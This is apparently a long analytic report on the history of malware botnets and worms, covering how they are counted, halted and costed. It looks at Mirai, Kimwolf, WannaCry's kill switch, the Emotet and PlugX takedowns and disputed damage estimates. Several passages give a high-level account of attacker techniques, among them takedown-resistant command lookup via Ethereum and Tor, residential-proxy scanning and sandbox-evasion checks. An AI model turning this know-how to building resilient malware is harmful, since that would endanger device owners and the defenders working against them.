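Counting programs by code descent is the easiest rule to apply, but descent has no natural starting point. Antonakakis and colleagues describe Mirai as an evolution of BASHLITE, an older malware family whose passwords it mostly reused. Using the scanning signature to test for descent will count any program that reuses Mirai's scanner as Mirai, even if the rest of the program is new, and will miss variants that use a different scanner.

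The answer to a forecasting question could depend on which rule is used. If the question had been whether Mirai would infect 500,000 devices by the end of 2016, the telescope data would have supported a yes under the first rule, but no published figure could have settled it under the other two.

Whether control was lost also depends on which rule is used. Each operator could direct their own bots, so nobody had lost control of a botnet. But from 30 September 2016, nobody, including Mirai's creators, could stop other people from running or changing the program.

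### Eleven11bot: 86,400 devices or fewer than 5,000

In early 2025, security firms disagreed about the size and identity of a botnet called Eleven11bot. SecurityWeek reports that Nokia's Deepfield team announced it on 28 February and estimated that it had about 30,000 devices, mostly security cameras and video recorders. The following Tuesday, the Shadowserver Foundation put the total at 86,400.

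A day later, GreyNoise (2025), a company that monitors internet scanning, said the true number was probably below 5,000. It explained that the larger count came from researchers mistaking a text pattern for a sign of infection, when the pattern was part of the normal remote-management protocol of devices with HiSilicon chips. GreyNoise also concluded that Eleven11bot was probably a Mirai variant with one new way of breaking in, rather than a distinct botnet.

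The locations of the devices support GreyNoise's criticism. Shadowserver found the most in the United States (25,000), followed by the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. GreyNoise examined 1,400 suspected addresses and saw 1,042 of them scanning or attacking its sensors. Of those 1,042, 61 percent were in Iran. Two samples of the same botnet should not differ so much, so one count probably measured mainly something other than the botnet.

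GreyNoise's own figure of 5,000 is less certain than its criticism of Shadowserver's. GreyNoise had observed about a thousand active addresses, and its post does not explain how it got from there to 5,000. Nokia did not accept the lower figure and said that Friday, according to Cybersecurity Dive, that more than 30,000 devices were taking part in attacks. GreyNoise's sensors detect devices that scan, whereas Nokia was counting devices that attack, and a device can do one without the other. The evidence is enough to reject 86,400 but not to choose between 5,000 and 30,000. A question about whether the botnet had more than 10,000 devices would have had credible sources on both sides within a week of the announcement.

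### Aisuru and Kimwolf: one botnet or two?

Aisuru ran on Linux devices such as routers and cameras, and Kimwolf runs mainly on Android TV boxes. *Kimwolf v7*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes them as separate codebases under the same operators. CyberScoop instead calls Kimwolf an Android variant of Aisuru.

The evidence that the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets had a common operator is fairly strong. KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Benefited from the Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets?* (2026) reports that the Chinese security firm XLab had suspected this since October 2025, partly because the two programs shared code changes. On 8 December, XLab saw a single internet address distributing both. That alone is not conclusive, since a supplier could distribute malware for two unrelated groups. But according to Xakep.ru's *Aisuru и Kimwolf. Как хакеры превратили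 прокси в инструмент заражения* (2026), the botnets also used the same installation scripts, and their Android files carried the same signing certificates. The article adds that Kimwolf may have carried out some attacks that analysts had credited to Aisuru, and that both programs were found on the same devices. Adding the two botnets' totals could therefore count some devices twice.

Kimwolf could reach devices that Mirai's scanner could not. Residential proxy services sell access to home internet connections, which makes a customer's traffic appear to come from a household. Kimwolf's operators used these services to search home networks for TV boxes with a debugging port that required no password. A network telescope receives no traffic from a search inside a home network, so published botnet sizes depend on other methods. These sizes also cover different combinations of botnets. The Hacker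 News' *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* (2026) gives a count by the network company Lumen, and TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices* gives XLab's. Root.cz's *Botnet AISURU/Kimwolf vytvořil rekordní DDoS útok o síle 31,4 Tbps* draws on a quarterly report by Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) gives the official figure.

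| Source of the count | Period | Botnets included | Infected devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumen | Mid-October 2025 | Kimwolf | 800,000 |
| XLab | December 2025 | Kimwolf | About 1.8 million |
| Cloudflare | End of 2025 | Aisuru and Kimwolf | Up to 4 million |
| US Justice Department | March 2026 | Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | More than 3 million |

Cloudflare's maximum for two botnets is higher than the Justice Department's minimum for four. The figures could both be correct, since one is "up to" and the other "more than", and Kimwolf may have shrunk in between. Neither figure shows how large Kimwolf was on a particular day.

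Defenders tried repeatedly to cut the operators off. From October 2025, Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 command servers, but Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* reports that the operators set up replacements within hours. In December, unknown parties took down Kimwolf's command domains two or three times, depending on the account. On 2 January 2026, the start-up Synthient published the proxy-service weakness that Kimwolf relied on, which slowed its spread somewhat, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). On 19 March, US authorities seized domains and servers belonging to all four botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against their operators.

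By then, Kimwolf's developers had prepared for such a seizure. Version 7, which Unit 42 found on 3 February, gets its command server's address from a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, where no domain company can remove the record. If that fails, it contacts a server hidden behind the anonymity network Tor. The developers had also removed all the code for scanning and breaking into devices. Unit 42 thinks separate loaders now install the program, so a Kimwolf bot does even less of its own spreading than a Mirai bot did.

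What happened after March is less clear. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* describes the botnet as running the new code in August 2026, months after the seizure. But Unit 42 discovered that code six weeks before the seizure, and the linked command servers it describes also date from before 4 February. This is good evidence that the developers planned to survive a takedown, but weak evidence that they did. CyberScoop adds that version 7 may be the work of new people using a notorious name, in which case Kimwolf might have survived only as code descended from the original and run by different operators.

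### Did arrests change anything for the lineage?

Three men eventually pleaded guilty in a US court to various charges, some of them related to Mirai. The original botnet had lost its lead by mid-October 2016, before anyone had publicly identified its author, so the prosecutions cannot explain its decline. The study's data end five days after the arrest of the suspected Deutsche Telekom attacker, too soon to show much about the arrest's effect. The attacks on Lonestar had stopped two weeks before the arrest.

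When a botnet's operator is arrested or its servers are disabled, other people can compete for the same vulnerable devices. Clubic reports that the number of bots contacting Aisuru's servers rose from about 50,000 to nearly 200,000 a day in September 2025, just after US authorities dismantled the RapperBot botnet. The timing suggests that Aisuru took over RapperBot's devices, but does not prove it.

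In May 2026, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man from Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, according to KrebsOnSecurity. It is too early to say what his arrest has changed. StormWall, a company that sells protection against denial-of-service attacks, said in June that the March takedown had brought no improvement in Russia, as CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reports. StormWall has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and other botnets could be keeping the level of attacks steady.

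People were still building new botnets from Mirai's code almost ten years after its release. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) reported one in August 2026. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026) summarises a report by the security organisations Pulsedive and Spamhaus, which found 24 percent more command servers worldwide in the second half of 2025. Hundreds of Mirai variants were in circulation, but the increase covers command servers in general, so it does not measure Mirai's own growth. The convictions may have discouraged some people from using the code, though nobody has measured that effect, but they did not take it out of use.

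## Does a kill switch pulled by a stranger show that control was lost?

In May 2017, a researcher with no connection to WannaCry's authors stopped most of the worm's damage by registering an internet domain. This proves that somebody else could stop the worm, but not that its authors had lost control of it, because they could have registered the same domain hours earlier.

### How WannaCry stopped

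WannaCry encrypted the files on Windows computers and demanded $300 in bitcoin to restore them. Each new copy first tried to reach a web address made of random-looking letters. If it got a response, it exited. Otherwise, it installed itself, attacked other computers and encrypted files. At first nobody had registered the domain, so the attack went ahead.

Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic who writes as MalwareTech, described the halt a day later in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). On the afternoon of Friday 12 May, he ran a copy of the worm, saw it look up an unregistered domain and registered the domain without yet knowing what it did. This was routine, since he had registered several thousand malware domains in the previous year to use as sinkholes. An employee who read the code told him that the registration had set off the encryption,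 while another researcher, Darien Huss, had just posted the opposite. Hutchins ran a test and found that the worm did nothing while it could reach the domain, but encrypted his test files once he blocked the connection.

The kill switch only partly halted WannaCry. Files that the worm had already encrypted stayed encrypted. According to Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), an installed copy checked the domain again only when the computer restarted, and it stopped scanning after 24 hours. Copies already scanning could therefore have kept breaking into computers for up to a day, although the new copies they planted would exit if they could reach the domain. Some networks may have blocked the domain as suspicious, which would have left their computers unprotected.

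Someone also had to keep the domain online. Attackers, some of them using Mirai botnets, repeatedly flooded its servers with traffic. If they had knocked the domain offline, new copies would have started encrypting files again.

### Why was the check there?

WannaCry's creators may have intended the domain check as an emergency stop in case the worm got out of hand. Hutchins came to believe that it was a badly designed defence against analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and some sandboxes answer every request for a web address, even an unregistered one. Malware can therefore check for a sandbox by contacting an unregistered domain, and exit if it gets a reply. The Necurs malware tests five random domains for this purpose. WannaCry tested a single fixed domain, so registering it made every copy that could reach it exit as if it were in a sandbox.

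Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, found neither the kill switch explanation nor the sandbox explanation satisfactory. Researchers register such domains so often that somebody was bound to register this one quickly, and there were much better ways to build either a kill switch or a sandbox test. Digital signatures like Conficker's, for example, would have kept strangers from triggering a stop command. Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a report for the security firm Sophos, considers the sandbox explanation more likely but accepts that only the worm's authors could confirm it.

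The check's effect matters more to the question of control than its purpose. Anyone who knew the domain could stop new copies by registering it, and the worm's creators knew it before anyone else. Records of domain lookups put the start of the outbreak at about 8 a.m. UTC. Hutchins did not return from lunch until about 2:30 p.m. British time (1:30 p.m. UTC), so the creators had at least five and a half hours to act. They may not have wanted to stop the worm. If the check was only a sandbox test, they may not have realised they could.

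### Copies that ignored the domain

Hutchins warned that nothing prevented the worm's authors from removing the check and trying again. Edited versions appeared within two days. On 14 May, Matt Suiche announced in *WannaCry* (msuiche, 2017) that registering a second domain had temporarily stopped a new wave of attacks. A day later, Check Point Research reported in *WannaCry* (2017) that it had registered another, which was receiving about one connection a second. The versions with new domains hardly spread, and Kryptos Logic thought that whoever released them must have meant researchers to find the domains, since deleting the check would have been just as easy.

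A version that ignored the check spread much more widely. Somebody uploaded it to a public malware scanner on 14 May 2017, and by late 2018 it was the most common version in Sophos's data. Between October and December 2018, Sophos blocked 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers' computers, involving 12,481 different files. The original WannaCry file accounted for only 40 attempts. Mackenzie's team obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for 97.8 percent of the attempts. All of them bypassed the check and had a damaged payload that could not encrypt anything.

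These figures probably understate how common the original was. Sophos's data came from computers with internet access, where nearby copies of the original could usually reach the domain and stop. But the edited versions had an advantage, because the domain did not stop them and they left no encrypted files to alert owners. They also gave infected computers some protection, because working copies of WannaCry skipped computers that already had a broken one.

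Someone without the source code appears to have made the changes by editing the finished program. Mackenzie takes this as a sign that the original authors did not make them. If so, strangers had stopped the original and also released versions that its authors could no longer stop by registering the domain. These versions are better evidence of lost control than the fact that a stranger stopped the original.

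### What the domain's traffic measured

In the first two weeks, Kryptos Logic counted about 727,000 addresses that probably belonged to victims. In December 2017, it reported about 900 million connections since the outbreak and at least 100 million a month. A year later, TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers* reported more than 17 million connections from over 630,000 addresses in one week, a rate of about 73 million connections a month. Jamie Hankins of Kryptos Logic put the total for June 2019 at about 60 million, so traffic was probably falling slowly.

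A connection to the kill-switch domain could come from a new break-in, an infected computer restarting, or a curious person with a web browser. Hutchins explained in MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017) that thousands of people clicked on links to the domain after the news spread, and that his public live count did not filter them out. Kryptos Logic called its figure of 900 million a lower bound on successful break-ins, but its analysis in May had listed restarts as another source of connections.

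Some connections may also have come from copies that the domain did not stop. About half of the edited files that Mackenzie examined had a changed or deleted web address. The others apparently still contacted the original domain but ignored the answer. Hankins described the 60 million connections in June 2019 as attacks that the kill switch had prevented, so that estimate of prevented attacks may be too high.

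The early press figure of more than 200,000 infected computers has a similar problem. Kryptos Logic presumed that the figure came from its own sinkhole. Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, pointed out in a Newswise release that computers counted this way had reached the domain, which made the malware exit. Kryptos Logic separately estimated that WannaCry had encrypted files on a few hundred thousand computers before the halt. This estimate is less certain than the count of addresses because the sinkhole could not have recorded those infections as they happened.

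### Emotet's operators lose their servers

Emotet was a botnet that spread mainly through spam email and installed other malware, such as programs that stole bank passwords. About every 15 minutes, each infected computer tried to contact servers on a list, which relayed messages to and from the operators. In January 2021, police outside the United States gained access to some of the operators' servers and replaced an update file that infected computers would download. The new file changed the computers' encryption keys and gave them a list of police servers to contact instead.

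An FBI agent described the operation in the Justice Department's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021). Police had found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between 1 April 2020 and 22 January 2021. More than 45,000 of them seemed to be in the United States and still infected. By 19 February, about 2,000 US computers, or roughly 4 percent of that number, had received the police file. A computer could receive it only if it was switched on and contacted the right server. The 45,000 may also include some computers that owners had already cleaned or that had changed addresses.

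The file cut computers off from Emotet's operators but left any other malware in place. Police also sent out an uninstaller, yet the botnet returned within the year. The operators had built it with spam and could build another the same way, so its return does not mean that they regained the computers they had lost.

### PlugX changes hands for $7

The self-spreading version of PlugX seems to have stayed active after its operators lost interest in it. In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, Szappanos describes outbreaks in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria in 2022 and early 2023. In September 2023, when nothing was answering at the worm's command address, Aimé and Meslay of the French security firm Sekoia took over the address for $7. Sekoia had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record, but saw connections from 2.5 million IP addresses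 in six months and 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day.

Unlike Conficker, PlugX accepted commands without a signature. Part of the encryption key was in every copy, and the server supplied the rest. One reply from the server could make PlugX delete itself from a computer, but it would remain on any infected USB drive. A second method sent the computer a cleaning program that could also remove PlugX from a USB drive if the drive was plugged in. Because this would have rearranged people's files, the campaign mainly used the self-delete command.

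According to The Stack, Sekoia let national authorities decide whether to delete the worm, an approach it called "sovereign disinfection". Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 expressed interest in deletion and 10 went ahead. The operation sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 addresses, or nearly 11 per address, possibly because several computers shared an address or infected drives brought the worm back.

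The Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks between August 2024 and 3 January 2025. At least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. A success rate can't be calculated from these figures because the second counts addresses rather than computers, but an FBI agent told the court in December 2024 that numerous US computers were still infected.

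### The legal basis for deletion

The FBI's authority came from Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. The rule allows a judge to issue one warrant for remote searches of computers if they are in five or more judicial districts and someone has damaged them in violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law used against Morris.

The rule permits officers to search computers and to "seize or copy" information, but it does not mention deletion. In the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant, the FBI agent treated PlugX itself as the evidence and the instrument of the crime, so deleting it counted as seizing it. The FBI had already used this rule in April 2021 to seek permission to uninstall web shells, a kind of back door, from Microsoft Exchange email servers (Justice Department, 2021).

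Owners of infected computers did not have to consent to the deletion of PlugX and learned of it afterwards through their internet providers. The FBI tested the command first, and the warrant barred agents from collecting the contents of people's files. The FBI agent asked to delay the notices because publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware. The hackers could have released a new version, but it is unclear how they could have changed existing copies, which apparently took orders from an address that French police now controlled.

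The Emotet warrant was narrower, covering the keys and server lists. The FBI requested it only as a precaution, because foreign police had placed the file. For PlugX, the Paris prosecutor's office supervised the wider operation. Hutchins had no comparable legal problem because he only registered an available domain and sent no commands to anyone's computer.

### Does an outside halt show that the author had lost control?

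The argument that a stranger's use of a kill switch shows the author had lost control is roughly that an author still in control would have stopped the program first or prevented the stranger from stopping it.

Hutchins's success against WannaCry does not show that its creators had lost control. They could have stopped new copies themselves, but they had released the worm to extort money and had little reason to stop it on the first morning. Their control was still limited, because they had no known way to send new commands to the copies.

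Emotet is a clearer counterexample. Police could redirect infected computers because those computers were still taking commands from the operators' servers. The seizure ended the operators' control over the computers that received the police file, but it is good evidence that they had control until then. The operators of another botnet, with more than 200,000 devices, were plainly still active, since they tried and failed to stop the FBI from taking it over, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

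The argument works best for PlugX, because the command address was already silent when Sekoia acquired it in September 2023. The operators had let their control lapse, although until then they could presumably have recovered it by renting the address again. Sekoia's purchase prevented this. The silent address is stronger evidence of lost control than anything Sekoia or the police did later.

Some police warrants allow a more direct test. The Emotet warrant let officers copy the information needed to determine whether the operators still controlled a computer after the intervention. A warrant for the Qakbot botnet, published by the Justice Department (2023), did the same. The results would show whether a takedown had worked, but not whether the operators had been in control before it.

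### What outsiders can observe

| Halt | Who did it | What stopped | What continued | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | A researcher | New copies of the original that could reach the domain | Edited versions; existing encryption | Still working in June 2019 |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Police | The operators' orders to computers that received the police file | Other malware already installed | The botnet returned within the year |
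| PlugX address, September 2023 | A security firm | Orders from anyone else through that address | Spread by USB drive | As long as defenders hold the address |
| PlugX deletion, 2024–2025 | Police and Sekoia | Copies on computers that received the command | Copies on USB drives and unreached computers | Until an infected drive brings the worm back |

Other researchers could verify most of these facts, for instance by repeating Hutchins's experiment with a copy of WannaCry. Claims about why WannaCry's creators included the check, whether they knew it could stop the worm, and whether they wanted to stop it are inferences. The claim that PlugX's operators could not have returned is also an inference.

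Investigators may also need to check why a worm stopped spreading. Stuxnet had an expiry date, after which it would have stopped spreading without any outsider acting. If a takedown had happened that same week, someone watching only the infection count could have credited the takedown.

A forecasting question about whether outsiders halted a program could be resolved within days if it states what must stop and for how long. The answer to "Did police halt Emotet?" would have changed between February 2021 and the end of that year. Resolving whether the author had lost control requires evidence from before the halt.

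## Why do estimates of malware damage disagree?

A forecasting question can ask how much harm a program did instead of whether its author still controlled it, but harm is also hard to settle. Published estimates for a single outbreak can differ by a factor of ten, and for the Morris worm by a factor of nearly a thousand. Estimators disagree about which losses count as damage, and they often have to guess how many victims there were. Many of the best-known figures also repeat one early estimate whose method nobody published.

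### The Morris worm: $100,000 or $98 million?

The lowest estimate of losses from the Morris worm, $100,000 to $10 million, comes from a Harvard researcher. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) reports this range along with figures from two laboratories. NASA's Ames Research Center estimated its loss at $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at $100,000, mostly for staff time. Together they come to $172,500, so the bottom of the researcher's range must be too low unless the laboratories overstated their costs.

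The top of the range is more plausible. At the appeals court's upper figure of $53,000 per site, about 190 sites would have produced a total of $10 million. At its lower figure of $200, that total would have required 50,000 sites, nearly as many as the number of host computers on the internet.

The much higher figures seem to begin with John McAfee, who directed an association of 11 companies that sold antivirus programs. The Los Angeles Times article *Damage From Computer Virus Set at $97 Million* reports his estimate, which he called "very conservative". He attributed $41.5 million to 2.076 million hours of computer downtime, at $20 an hour, and $29.4 million to lost productivity. The remaining $26 million or so presumably covers shutting systems down, searching for the worm and removing it.

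McAfee's count of idle hours explains much of the gap. He thought the worm had infected 7.3 percent of 85,000 systems, or about 6,200. If only those systems were idle, his count would mean two weeks of downtime for each, but most sites had removed the worm within two days. Spread across all 85,000 systems, the hours come to about one day each, so he was apparently including computers that their owners had only disconnected from the network. People could still have used many of these for local work. At his rate of $20 an hour, two days of downtime for the infected machines would have cost about $6 million.

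The numbers then changed as people repeated them. *Worms, Viruses, etc*, a set of Harvard slides by Bradner, gives "$98 million in downtime" and credits the magazine Network World. This is probably a version of McAfee's total, but he attributed less than half of it to downtime. *The NSA versus Morris* (Botezatu, 2008) gives GAO's range as $10 million to $100 million. The lower figure is a hundred times too high and the upper one ten times too high.

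### NotPetya: adding up what companies disclosed

The total damage is easier to check for NotPetya, the worm that Russia used against Ukraine in June 2017, because several large victims told investors what it had cost them. Even these figures grew over time. The drug maker Merck first reported $135 million in lost sales and $175 million in other costs, according to CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M*. By the end of 2017 its estimate was $870 million, as Insurance Journal (2019) reports. It later claimed losses of more than $1.4 billion in a case against its insurers, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. The delivery company FedEx first disclosed $300 million, but Verisk, which supplies data to insurers, later put the impact at about $1 billion.

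The Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* gives early loss figures for the shipping company Maersk, the food company Mondelez and the medical transcription provider Nuance. Dark Reading later put Maersk's loss at nearly $300 million. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), a study of losses from 24 major cyber events since 1998, puts Nuance's loss at $90 million.

| Company | Early figure | Later or higher figure |
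|---|---|---|
| Merck | $310 million | More than $1.4 billion |
| FedEx | $300 million | About $1 billion |
| Maersk | $200 million | Nearly $300 million |
| Mondelez | About $150 million | About $150 million |
| Nuance | $68 million | $90 million |
| Total | About $1 billion | About $2.9 billion |

The usual figure for NotPetya is $10 billion. Johansmeyer attributes it to the White House, citing a 2018 Wired article, and considers it the most credible estimate available, but he gives no calculation behind it. The alternatives he discusses are no better supported. One of them, $8 billion, was an offhand remark he himself had made at an insurance workshop. He excluded an estimate of $3 billion to $57 billion by RAND, a research organisation, as an extreme outlier, although its low end almost matches the higher total in the table.

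If the $10 billion estimate is right, about $7 billion of the damage must have come from victims not in the table. NotPetya also infected hundreds of other companies, as well as banks, power stations and government agencies in Ukraine. If these victims lost an average of $10 million each, it would take 700 of them to account for the $7 billion. Maersk's security chief told Dark Reading that the worm had hit two US companies harder than his own, but he may have meant Merck and FedEx, which the table already includes.

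Losses at companies that the worm never infected could also explain the gap. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without borders*, found that the disruption spread from infected firms to their customers and amplified the initial drop in profits four-fold. MLex's *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* puts the customers' losses at $15 billion. These figures imply that the infected firms lost about $5 billion if the four-fold figure includes the initial drop, or about $4 billion if it doesn't. On that basis, $10 billion is more than the infected firms lost but less than they and their customers lost together.

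Adding up lost profits can still overstate the cost to the economy, since some of the lost business may have gone to rivals and some sales were only delayed. Merck reported that borrowing vaccine doses from a US government stockpile reduced its 2017 sales by about $125 million, and that replacing the doses added about the same amount in 2018. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the borrowing to a production shutdown that NotPetya caused. An estimate that ended with 2017 would have included those sales as losses.

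### What the Merck case tested

An insurance claim can be a stricter test of a loss figure than a statement to investors, because the policy defines the loss and the insurers have a reason to dispute it. *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 2023) describes policies that covered physical loss or damage to Merck's property, including corrupted data, as well as its actual losses and extra expenses while its equipment was out of action. Together the policies provided up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible.

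Most of the insurers refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action". Many settled with Merck during the case, leaving eight insurers and about $699 million of coverage in dispute. In May 2023, the appeals court ruled that the exclusion did not apply.

The court did not decide how much Merck had lost. The $699 million was the remaining insurers' share of the coverage, and the $1.4 billion was still Merck's own figure. Merck's reported lost sales, $260 million for 2017 and $150 million for 2018, account for only part of that claim. The other $1 billion or so presumably came from repairs, idle factories and other costs. NotPetya therefore cost Merck less than $1 billion according to its 2017 estimate, but more than that according to its insurance claim.

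### Where the multi-billion figures come from

Several of the largest estimates for older outbreaks come from mi2g, a British security firm. Johansmeyer found eight estimates of the cost of MyDoom, an email worm that appeared in late January 2004. Five were $38 billion and one, from mi2g, was $38.5 billion. The five are probably copies of mi2g's figure, which apparently comes from a press release of 1 February, less than a week after the worm appeared. He found no published method behind mi2g's estimates. *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, gives a different mi2g estimate for MyDoom, $22.6 billion.

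Johansmeyer collected nine estimates of the damage from ILOVEYOU, an email worm of 2000, ranging from $7.7 billion to about $15 billion. He chose $15 billion because three of the nine were at that end, though he accepted that the three might have a common source. For MyDoom and three other outbreaks, he had relied on mi2g to choose between competing figures. The mailing-list post gives mi2g's estimate for ILOVEYOU as $8.8 billion, so relying on mi2g again would have lowered his figure by about 40 percent. The research firm Computer Economics, cited by Pinsent Masons, put the cost of all viruses in 2000 at $17.1 billion. If that total and Johansmeyer's $15 billion were both right, ILOVEYOU would have caused almost nine-tenths of that year's damage.

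The usual estimate of Conficker's damage is $9.1 billion. Johansmeyer found this figure, or one close to it, in four sources and thought that such matching estimates were probably duplicates. He did not identify the original calculation, but the figure can be compared with an estimate whose assumptions are known. Redmond Channel Partner (2004) describes a paper in which Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson modelled a worst-case worm. They estimated that it would cause about $50 billion of damage if it hit 50 million Windows computers, or $1,000 per computer, including lost productivity, repairs, lost data and damaged systems. Less favourable assumptions roughly doubled the total.

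Conficker infected about 6 or 7 million addresses in late 2009, so a damage estimate of $9.1 billion works out to $1,300 to $1,500 per address. That is more than Weaver and Paxson's lower figure for a worm that destroys data, although Conficker mostly sat idle and many owners never removed it. At that lower figure, MyDoom would have had to do worst-case damage to 38 million computers to reach its estimated total. Only 8 million computers had contacted Microsoft for the tool that removed Blaster, a widespread worm from the previous year.

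A damage estimate can reasonably include the cost of inspecting computers that the worm never infected. Computer Economics put the cost of Code Red at $2.6 billion, according to Pinsent Masons. About $1.1 billion went on cleaning infected systems and inspecting more than 8 million servers, or less than $140 per server. The other $1.5 billion was lost productivity. Inspections might also explain part of the $9.1 billion estimate for Conficker, but without a published method nobody can tell how much.

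The $4 billion figure for WannaCry has a clearer origin. Cyence, a firm that models cyber losses for insurers, produced it, and CBS News reported it on 16 May 2017, four days after the outbreak began, under a headline that losses "could reach" $4 billion. Johansmeyer uses the same number as the actual loss and gives no range. Atlas Magazine's *Cyber-attacks, a worrisome risk for insurers and reinsurers* gives $4 billion to $8 billion, with the early projection as the minimum.

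### Surveys and standard costs

Survey-based totals can be far larger still. InformationWeek's *Study Finds Computer Viruses and Hacking Take $1.6 Trillion Toll* reported a worldwide estimate, apparently for 2000, that was over 90 times the Computer Economics total for viruses in that year. The survey also covered hacking, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. The estimated US share was $266 billion across about 50,000 firms, or an average of $5.3 million per firm. That share was more than 2.5 percent of the country's economic output.

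Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explained in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) how such totals go wrong. A few victims suffer most of the losses, so even a large random sample may contain very few of them. Researchers also rarely verify what people report. If a survey questions 1,000 people to represent 200 million adults, each answer stands for 200,000 people, and one respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total. Errors do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero to offset an exaggerated one.

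InformationWeek's research editor defended its estimate by pointing to "the broadest sampling ever achieved in the security industry". A larger sample reduces the weight of each answer but does not make the answers more accurate.

Multiplying the number of victims by a standard cost can also make estimates too high. In 2023, criminals stole data through a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit. Two estimates used a cost of $165 per exposed record, which gave totals of between $9.9 billion and $15.8 billion. Johansmeyer applied the same formula to Wilton Re, an insurer with 1.2 million exposed records, and got a loss of $198 million, nearly 80 percent of its yearly premiums from life and health insurance. He considered this unrealistic, and several insurers told him they thought the total loss from the MOVEit thefts was below $1 billion. The interviews were informal, but the insurers had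 claims to compare with the formula's results.

### How reliable is the history since 1998?

Johansmeyer collected 93 estimates from 20 sources for events that cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and affected many victims. Eight of the sources were popular articles that listed costly attacks. He describes his figure for Chernobyl, a 1998 computer virus, as "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". For the Nimda worm, he had two estimates, $635 million and $1.5 billion, both from questionable sources, and he used the higher one.

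His figures for the 24 events add up to about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, but his totals for groups of events add up to about $378 billion. He had previously published lower totals, $310.4 billion for 21 events in War on the Rocks and $326.4 billion in The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about single events. SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, for which he relied on mi2g to choose a figure, account for $203.5 billion, or 57 percent of the $356 billion.

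Other experts had accused mi2g of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. Johansmeyer suggests that this criticism may be the best sign of the firm's credibility, which is a weak argument. A comparison with Computer Economics is more informative. InformationWeek's *Losses From Viruses Reach 5-Year High Swell* reports that Computer Economics put worldwide losses from all virus attacks at $13 billion, apparently for 2003. Johansmeyer's five events for that year come to about $67 billion before he adjusts for inflation. The two firms may have defined losses differently, but five events cannot have cost five times as much as all the attacks that year.

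The choice of source affects some conclusions about this history more than others. Johansmeyer argues that even exaggerated cyber losses are small beside those from natural disasters, which caused $320 billion in losses in 2024 alone. Lower cyber estimates would strengthen that argument. He also finds that cyber losses fell sharply after 2007, with 82 percent of the total coming from 1998 to 2004. This finding depends much more on the choice of source, because mi2g supplied many of the early figures, while insurers and specialist modelling firms informed several of the later ones. Part of the apparent decline may therefore be a change in who made the estimates.

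### Which outbreaks reach $1 billion?

A forecasting question with a damage threshold has all these problems too. The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires at least 100 deaths or at least $1 billion of economic damage in 2021 dollars. In a copy from November 2025, 135 forecasters gave it a combined probability of 75 percent. No past outbreak would meet the AI condition, but the cost estimates for those outbreaks show how the damage threshold would work.

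The table shows the lowest and highest estimates discussed above or collected by Johansmeyer, in the dollars of the time. The last column converts them to 2021 dollars, assuming inflation of 3 percent a year, the rate he used in earlier work. The table also includes the July 2024 outage caused by a faulty CrowdStrike security update, because the published estimates for that outage distinguish economic from insured losses.

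| Event | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Which reach $1 billion in 2021 dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | $100,000 | $98 million | Neither |
| Melissa, 1999 | $80 million | $1.5 billion | Highest only |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | $7.7 billion | About $15 billion | Both |
| Nimda, 2001 | $635 million | $1.5 billion | Both |
| Slammer, 2003 | $750 million | $1.2 billion | Both |
| MyDoom, 2004 | $4 billion | $38.5 billion | Both |
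| Sasser, 2004 | $500 million | $500 million | Neither |
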